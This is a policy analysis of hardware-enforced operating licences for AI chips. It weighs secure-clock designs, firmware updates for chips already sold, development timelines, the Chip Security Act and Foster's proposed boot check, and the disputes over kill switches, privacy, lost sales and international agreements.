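Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have a "global timer register", which programs can read to compare the speed of different versions of a calculation. Nvidia presents it as a performance-tuning tool and doesn't claim that it keeps counting without power or resists changes by the owner. Nvidia may have left a small clock out of its specifications, but a licensing authority couldn't rely on an undocumented one.

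A server normally has a battery-powered clock on its motherboard, and its management controller has a separate network connection. The controller could use the clock to request new licences on schedule and deliver them to the accelerator modules. But the clock and controller couldn't enforce an expiry date, because the owner can set the clock or move the modules to another server.

Adding the clock to the module looks more promising. Nvidia's Ampere cards come with and without a CEC, which shows that a manufacturer can put different security chips around the same GPU. A revised module could include a small security chip with its own oscillator and battery. The GPU's firmware would stop the GPU unless it regularly received a signed message from that chip.

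The manufacturer would have to pair the clock with the GPU at the factory; otherwise, an owner could replace the clock. Each message from the clock would also need to answer a fresh nonce from the GPU. The clock would use negligible power compared with the card's draw of up to 350 watts, but protecting the clock's battery and wiring would be much harder than powering it. If the GPU had no existing way to exchange these messages, the manufacturer would still have to redesign it.

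### What commercial licences show

A customer who doesn't buy an Intel On Demand licence still has a working processor, whereas a chip whose operating licence expires is useless until its owner renews the licence. Intel's customers therefore have much less reason to attack the licence check.

Nvidia's virtual GPU software is closer to a renewal scheme. It lets several virtual machines (simulated computers on one physical server) share a GPU. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server for a limited time and has to renew it, so data centres can evidently cope with regular renewals. However, the licence covers only the software, and an owner can use the GPU without it. The same is true of the five-year software subscription that Nvidia includes with the H100 card and customers activate online.

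In 2021, Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, a restriction that many owners wanted to defeat. The cards had to detect mining and slow it down while leaving games at full speed. By 2022, mining software could bypass the limit. A licence check wouldn't have the same weakness, because it doesn't need to detect what a program is doing. But the case shows how easily a software bypass can spread, since every miner with an affected card could download the same program.

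### Open designs for the security module

A manufacturer wouldn't have to design the security module from scratch. OpenTitan is an open design for a complete security chip, and Caliptra is a block that designers build into a larger chip. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend such designs for the processor that would guard an accelerator, so the public can examine how the processor checks the rules.

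OpenTitan would suit a separate security chip on the module, and Caliptra would suit a check inside the GPU. Either could be a starting point for verifying firmware and protecting keys. The designers would have to add the licence rules, a protected record of used licences and a connection that could stop the accelerator. They would also need a battery and an enclosure, which are not part of a circuit design.

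A separate processor does not disturb the accelerator's own work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest this arrangement for monitoring AI workloads, but they are unsure how much of the accelerator's internal state the processor would need to access. Licensing mostly avoids this problem, because a processor that checks dates needs no access to the customer's data, and one that meters usage needs only a count.

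### How long development would take

The published estimates range from a few months to several years, but they describe different products:

| Estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie, firmware | A first working version of a licence check that counts clock cycles | 3 months |
| Petrie, firmware | A more robust version of the same check | 6 months |
| Petrie, hardware | A more secure design in new chips | 2 to 4 years |
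| CNAS | Adequate hardware security, developed by leading companies | 18 months to 4 years |

Petrie calls his firmware estimate rough because he had no access to the chips' internal designs. He thought licensing could reach both new and existing chips within a year if they had the right security features. But his estimate doesn't include a protected clock or an enclosure, so a government can't use it to predict how soon calendar licences that keep running down while a chip is switched off would be available.

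Ansari's hardware estimate cites CNAS, so it doesn't independently confirm the CNAS estimate. Ansari notes that CNAS also allowed another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If companies started in late 2026, widespread use would come between 2032 and 2034. The estimated period begins only when companies commit to the work, so the estimate isn't refuted just because more than 18 months have passed since CNAS published it in January 2024.

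Ansari rates how ready each mechanism is but gives no dates. In April 2026 he put hardware-enforced licensing in the "requires R&D" category, along with built-in off-switches. He also rated two versions of a similar scheme that combines expiring licences with remote attestation. A version built on existing commercial security features is "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. A version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips still requires research and development.

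The two ratings help reconcile Petrie's six-month estimate with the longer ones. A firmware check might soon be secure enough for use with a cloud company that fears an audit, but the buyer of a smuggled server could attack the check with tools it was never meant to withstand. Petrie and colleagues, quoted by Ansari, expect high physical security to take "several years".

Ansari's ratings depend on published research, which can lag behind products. For example, he writes that confidential computing on GPUs doesn't yet support work spread over several chips, but Nertney and Mandakolathur had already described support for up to eight GPUs in August 2025. This suggests that commercial demand is advancing some of the necessary parts faster than the policy literature records, although multi-GPU support doesn't itself provide a licence check.

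Commercial demand may not produce every component a licence check needs. Petrie and colleagues expect US export controls and companies' desire to protect their models to drive development. The desire to protect models gives manufacturers a reason to improve keys, encryption and attestation, but much less reason to build a clock that the chip's buyer can't stop. A government would probably have to require or pay for that clock.

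### Chips already sold

Only Nvidia can add a licence check to the firmware of its existing chips, because the chips reject firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. A government that wanted the check would therefore have to persuade Nvidia, which publicly opposes kill switches, or compel it by law.

Owners would then have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export applications. These measures could work on a company that plans to buy more chips from Nvidia, but they wouldn't work on a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose and doesn't apply for export licences.

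Installation would also have to be permanent. After loading the new firmware, the owner would raise the lowest firmware version the chip accepts, and a signed report from the chip would prove the change. Ampere cards without a CEC can't provide such a report, so the authority would have to inspect them or accept the owner's word. For new chips, the manufacturer could raise the lowest version at the factory.

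A faulty update could stop chips that are being used lawfully. Nvidia warns in its compatibility matrix that one version of the Hopper firmware, in one security mode, may cause a GPU to lose its connection to the server during boot. A licence update would also affect the boot process, on every chip that received it. Operators would want to try it on a few machines first, and to raise the lowest permitted firmware version only after the new one had run successfully for some time.

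An update can't add a battery or fuses, so the best method for existing chips may be Petrie's alternative, in which the chip sends a fresh random number to the authority at every start. The H100 already has most of what this requires. It has a unique identity, and its firmware already uses fresh random numbers to agree on a secret key (a Diffie–Hellman key exchange) when it sets up an encrypted connection. Nvidia would still have to find out whether an owner with physical access could make the random numbers repeat.

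Data centres that use Nvidia's online attestation service already depend on Nvidia in a way similar to how they would depend on a licensing authority. Nvidia lets isolated sites verify attestation reports locally, but a licensing scheme couldn't offer them an equivalent, because a site that could approve its own chips wouldn't need the authority.

If owners updated 95 percent of a million chips, the other 50,000 would still run without a licence, enough for five clusters of 10,000. Chips without the check would also become more attractive to smugglers once newer chips needed licences, and their resale price might rise.

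Chips sold before the change would make up a shrinking share of the total as manufacturers sold newer ones. If the number of chips in use doubled every year and none were retired, the older chips would make up half the total after one year and a sixteenth after four. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator lasts about three years. On that assumption, most of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be out of use by the end of 2028, before hardware on the slower end of CNAS's estimate reached the market. But an owner who couldn't buy replacements would have good reason to keep old chips running longer.

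## Legislation, industry and the dispute over chips that can be disabled

US Representative Bill Foster has proposed a law that would stop unlicensed AI chips from booting. The Chip Security Act, the bill that has come closest to passing, would require ways to find out whether smugglers have diverted exported chips, but it would not stop diverted chips from running.

### Foster's boot check

In May 2025 Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that he would introduce a bill directing regulators to write two sets of rules. The first would cover tracking chips to confirm that they were where their export licences allowed. The second would cover preventing chips from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

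The second rule would have allowed a chip to run only with export approval, but Foster's description didn't require that approval to expire. If regulators had accepted a permanent licence, the buyer in Japan could have activated his server lawfully, and it would have kept working after he sold it to Shanghai. A check for a permanent licence stops only the chips that smugglers divert before anyone activates them.

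The House bill that Foster helped launch later that month left out the boot rule. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes a bipartisan proposal by eight lawmakers to make chipmakers include technology that verifies a chip's location. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, is the lead sponsor and Foster the co-lead, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill.

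Foster has since returned to his original idea. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review, reports that he plans a stricter bill in the new year. Owners would need licences to operate advanced GPUs, and each chip would have to pass a licence check before it could connect. Until Foster publishes a text, it will be unclear to people outside his office whether these licences would expire, who would sign them or whether they would cover chips inside the United States. The bill would also need to define "connect", because if a chip needed a licence only to join an outside network, an owner could train models in an isolated data centre without one.

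### What the Chip Security Act would allow

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. Huizenga later offered a much longer version as an amendment to the House defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. The two differ on most of the points that matter for operating licences:

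| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on advanced chips before export | A way to verify whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited destination |
| Deadline for that requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of diversion | Exporters must report credible information promptly | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
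| Study of ways to alter smuggled chips | Required | Optional, under a general clause |
| Further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The law doesn't direct Commerce to require them |

Neither version mandates a boot-time licence. The June text lists four kinds of mechanism that could meet its first requirement:

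- periodic audits at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US-based or otherwise reliable company that it still controls all its chips
- a location check using signals to a trusted server
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

An operating licence alone wouldn't qualify, because a chip can hold a valid one anywhere in the world.

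Both versions would let the Commerce Department study operating licences. The 2025 bill requires the department to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and a boot-time licence fits that description. The June text drops the phrase but keeps a clause covering any other method the Secretary of Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, so the Secretary could choose whether to study licences. Both versions would require the department to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale.

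It is less clear whether the department could go on to require operating licences. The June text allows it to add "enhanced" mechanisms to exported chips, but under a separate clause, nothing in the text directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. Although an operating licence has the opposite default from a kill switch, it can also stop the chip, so the clause almost certainly covers it.

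However, the clause means only that the law doesn't require such a mechanism, not that the Secretary is forbidden to choose one. A future administration could argue that its power to require enhancements includes operating licences. Opponents would answer that Congress mentioned kill switches specifically to exclude them. A dependable legal basis for operating licences requires another law, such as the one Foster plans.

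CSIS describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting any feature that could disable a chip without due process. The June wording doesn't go that far, and the 2025 bill has no such clause.

If the June text became law at the end of 2026, the department would have until the end of 2027 to issue its first rule and until the end of 2028 to complete its first study of enhancements. It could then take two more years to require any of them. So even if the department chose an operating licence and the courts allowed it, the licence might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. The requirement would apply only to exported chips, because the text doesn't direct the Secretary to regulate chips in the United States.

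The Act could still help a future licensing authority, which needs fresh information about a chip before each renewal. The June text lets the department keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, but the record would be only as reliable as the checks behind it. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits needn't be random. An owner who knows the date can prepare for the auditors, as the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly did by using dummy servers.

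### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version would include the bill along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

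According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate's version included all three bills by November, and the Trump administration had engaged with lawmakers but had not endorsed the measures. By then, the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had increased the pressure on Nvidia.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the three bills in the final defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites people familiar with the talks who said the bills had changed very little. Congress had not yet passed the package or published its final text, so the clauses on kill switches and enhancements could still differ from the June version.

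The chances of passage look good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Shortly before Scott's decision became public, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing as high as 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

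### Support for tracking and opposition to disabling

Most of the Act's supporters have asked for a way to track chips rather than a way to disable them. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports the Act as a way to find out where advanced chips go. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that working prototypes of location checks already run on H100s. It also says that trade associations are making a circular demand by asking for proof that the technology works at global scale before any law requires its use.

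CNAS and Foster go further and support on-chip operating licences. But the committee's unanimous vote is weak evidence of how Congress would vote on such licences. The sponsors added the clause on kill switches to a bill that already had wide support, which suggests that disabling chips is much more contentious than finding them.

Nvidia has changed its position on tracking. Former staffers say the company told congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fool it (Freedom Bunker, *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026, relaying reporting by Semafor). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did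 not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where the chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

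This history is a reason to discount industry claims that location checks are infeasible, but it doesn't weaken Nvidia's separate objection to disabling chips. In August 2025 the company's chief security officer wrote that building back doors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers". An attacker who breaks into a licensing system may be able to stop the chips from working, while one who breaks into a tracking system learns where they are or falsifies their location.

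Nvidia published that post days after China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks and cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The Chinese government had its own reasons to promote domestic chips, so the regulator's questions are poor evidence of a hidden switch. They do show that a US proposal can make a foreign government suspicious of chips that contain no such mechanism.

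### Abuse of power and dependence on a foreign authority

An authority that can withhold licences from smugglers can also withhold them from lawful owners. Suppose a country has bought 50,000 accelerators with 30-day licences, which it can renew from day 20, and then falls out with Washington over tariffs. If Washington refused every renewal, all the chips would stop within 40 days. The possibility alone would give Washington leverage, so it might not have to refuse any.

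Supporters can reply that licensing rules could require several parties to sign each licence or approve each refusal. This would protect owners against one rogue official or agency, but it would do little for a foreign buyer if all the parties belonged to the US government or its close allies. Any rule that adds the buyer's own government must either leave the buyer dependent on the US or weaken American control over exports. If that government and its partners can complete a licence without US consent, they can keep diverted chips running, and if they can't, the US can stop lawful ones.

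Legal limits on the licensing authority could make owners' dependence on it easier to accept. The authority could publish its grounds for refusing a renewal, give notice and allow an appeal. But an owner who renews on schedule may have only ten days left on the licence when a refusal arrives, and a court would usually take longer than that to rule. A judge could order the authority to keep renewing the licence during the appeal, though a smuggler's front company could also appeal and keep its chips running in the meantime.

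Buyers already depend on Nvidia in some ways, since its chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The company could release an update that disables the chips, but owners can test an update first or decline to install it. An operating licence takes away that choice, because the chip stops working if the owner does nothing.

### Privacy

A calendar licence can keep a customer's work private, because neither the authority nor the chip has to record which model the customer is training or what data it uses.

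That answer is convincing for the file itself but not for the system around it. The applications show how many chips an owner has and when he adds or replaces them. If the chip must request a licence at every start, they also show how often it restarts. A limit on arithmetic operations requires a meter, whose readings could reveal how heavily the owner uses the chip. The more an authority relies on location or customer identity to detect smuggling, the more of this information it has to collect. The U.S. House of Representatives amendment already allows the government to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

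The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends on-site audits as an option for air-gapped data centres that can't answer location signals. A secret site could combine these audits with calendar licences delivered on a storage device, so that no automatic report would leave the building. Its owner would still have to let the auditors in, which some military users would refuse to do.

### Lost sales

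Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) compares the chip bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. The writer, who voted for the 1998 law as a congressman, expects some AI customers to avoid American chips for the same reason.

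The comparison seems to fit operating licences better than location checks, because after a dispute with Washington a customer can still use a chip that reports its location, but not one whose licence has expired.

Suppose a commercial buyer estimates a 1 percent chance each year that his licences will be cut off for political reasons. Over a server's five-year life, he has about a 5 percent chance of losing, on average, half its value. The expected loss is roughly 2.5 percent of the price, or $13,000 on a $540,000 server, which a modest discount could cover. But all his servers would stop together, so buying more wouldn't spread the risk, and a government that used them for defence or hospitals might refuse to buy them at any price.

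Townhall also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. This is weak evidence against chip security mechanisms, because US rules already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there. Huawei's growth is better evidence about the effects of bans than about the effects of conditions that would let a sale go ahead.

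Supporters argue that security mechanisms could open markets. The 2025 congressional text suggests that they could let more partner countries receive larger shipments with less delay, and both versions would have the Commerce Department recommend looser export rules for chips that include them. A chip that needs monthly approval is better than none for a country that can't otherwise get an export licence, but a country that can already buy chips freely would gain nothing. The department would also only recommend the looser rules, and a later administration could tighten them after customers had accepted the mechanism.

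### A shared vulnerability and the Clipper chip

Nvidia's post cites the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency designed it, and two federal agencies were each to hold half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could use the encryption and still block the government's access. Few customers bought the devices, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

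The parallel with Clipper, whose keys could expose private calls, is imperfect because a licensing key can't decrypt a customer's data. A stolen licensing key would help owners run chips without permission. To stop chips, an attacker would instead have to destroy the signing keys, block renewals or exploit a flaw in the check.

Clipper is still relevant to how governments introduce such mechanisms. Both keyholders were American agencies, so splitting the keys between them did not protect foreign customers from the US government. Blaze found the flaw after the government had committed to the design.

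Testing sample chips independently before a mandate is therefore the best reply to Nvidia's warning. The June amendment already requires the Commerce Department to study whether a mechanism would introduce new vulnerabilities.

Testing can't settle the dispute. Outside testers may miss a flaw, perhaps one that no update can correct. Testing also can't show how a future government will use a mechanism that works exactly as its designers intended. A successful test may therefore change the minds of opponents who worry about hackers, but it gives no reassurance to those who worry about how the US government will use the mechanism.

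### When the licence serves an international agreement

An agreement to limit AI development would need to cover the chips that the Chip Security Act leaves out. Export rules apply to chips that leave the United States, but a limit on AI training would mean little if American companies were exempt. The agreement would also have to cover Chinese manufacturers. If Huawei maintained its pace from the first half of 2026, it would add more than 1.1 million accelerators a year with no American licence check.

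Including every major manufacturer would weaken the objection about lost sales, because customers could no longer avoid the check by switching suppliers. It would also raise the value of chips from any country outside the agreement.

Deciding who signs licences becomes harder. Suppose the United States and China were the only members. If either could sign a licence alone, each could approve its own chips and neither would be bound. If both had to sign, either could stop the other's computing by refusing. Adding a neutral third keyholder and requiring any two of the three signatures would avoid a deadlock, but the third keyholder would then decide every dispute between the other two.

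Under export rules, the buyer depends on the seller's government and gets no comparable power in return. An agreement that required both governments to sign each licence would at least make the dependence mutual, because a government that refused to renew its rival's licences could expect the rival to do the same.

Designers could create batch licences that list chips from two countries, so that neither government could reject the other's chips without stopping some of its own. But the lists would reveal how many chips each country had, and any breakdown in relations could halt them all. A country with fewer chips, or with secret unlicensed ones, would have less to lose from a halt and might use that advantage in negotiations.

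Firmware would need the same joint control as licences. If Nvidia alone could sign firmware for American chips, the US government could order it to sign a version without the licence check, and the Chinese government could do the same with Huawei. Each government would therefore want a say in the other's firmware updates, including urgent security fixes, and granting that would be a much larger concession than letting a foreign inspector count servers.

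The agreement would also have to specify who may order a halt and on what evidence. An export authority can refuse a customer for selling his server to a prohibited buyer, and whether he sold it is a question of fact. Rival governments would have to decide whether a new AI system was dangerous enough to stop lawful computing in both countries, and they might disagree in good faith. If continued operation required both signatures, either government could force a halt on weak evidence, but requiring both to agree to a halt would let the government that was ahead in AI block it.
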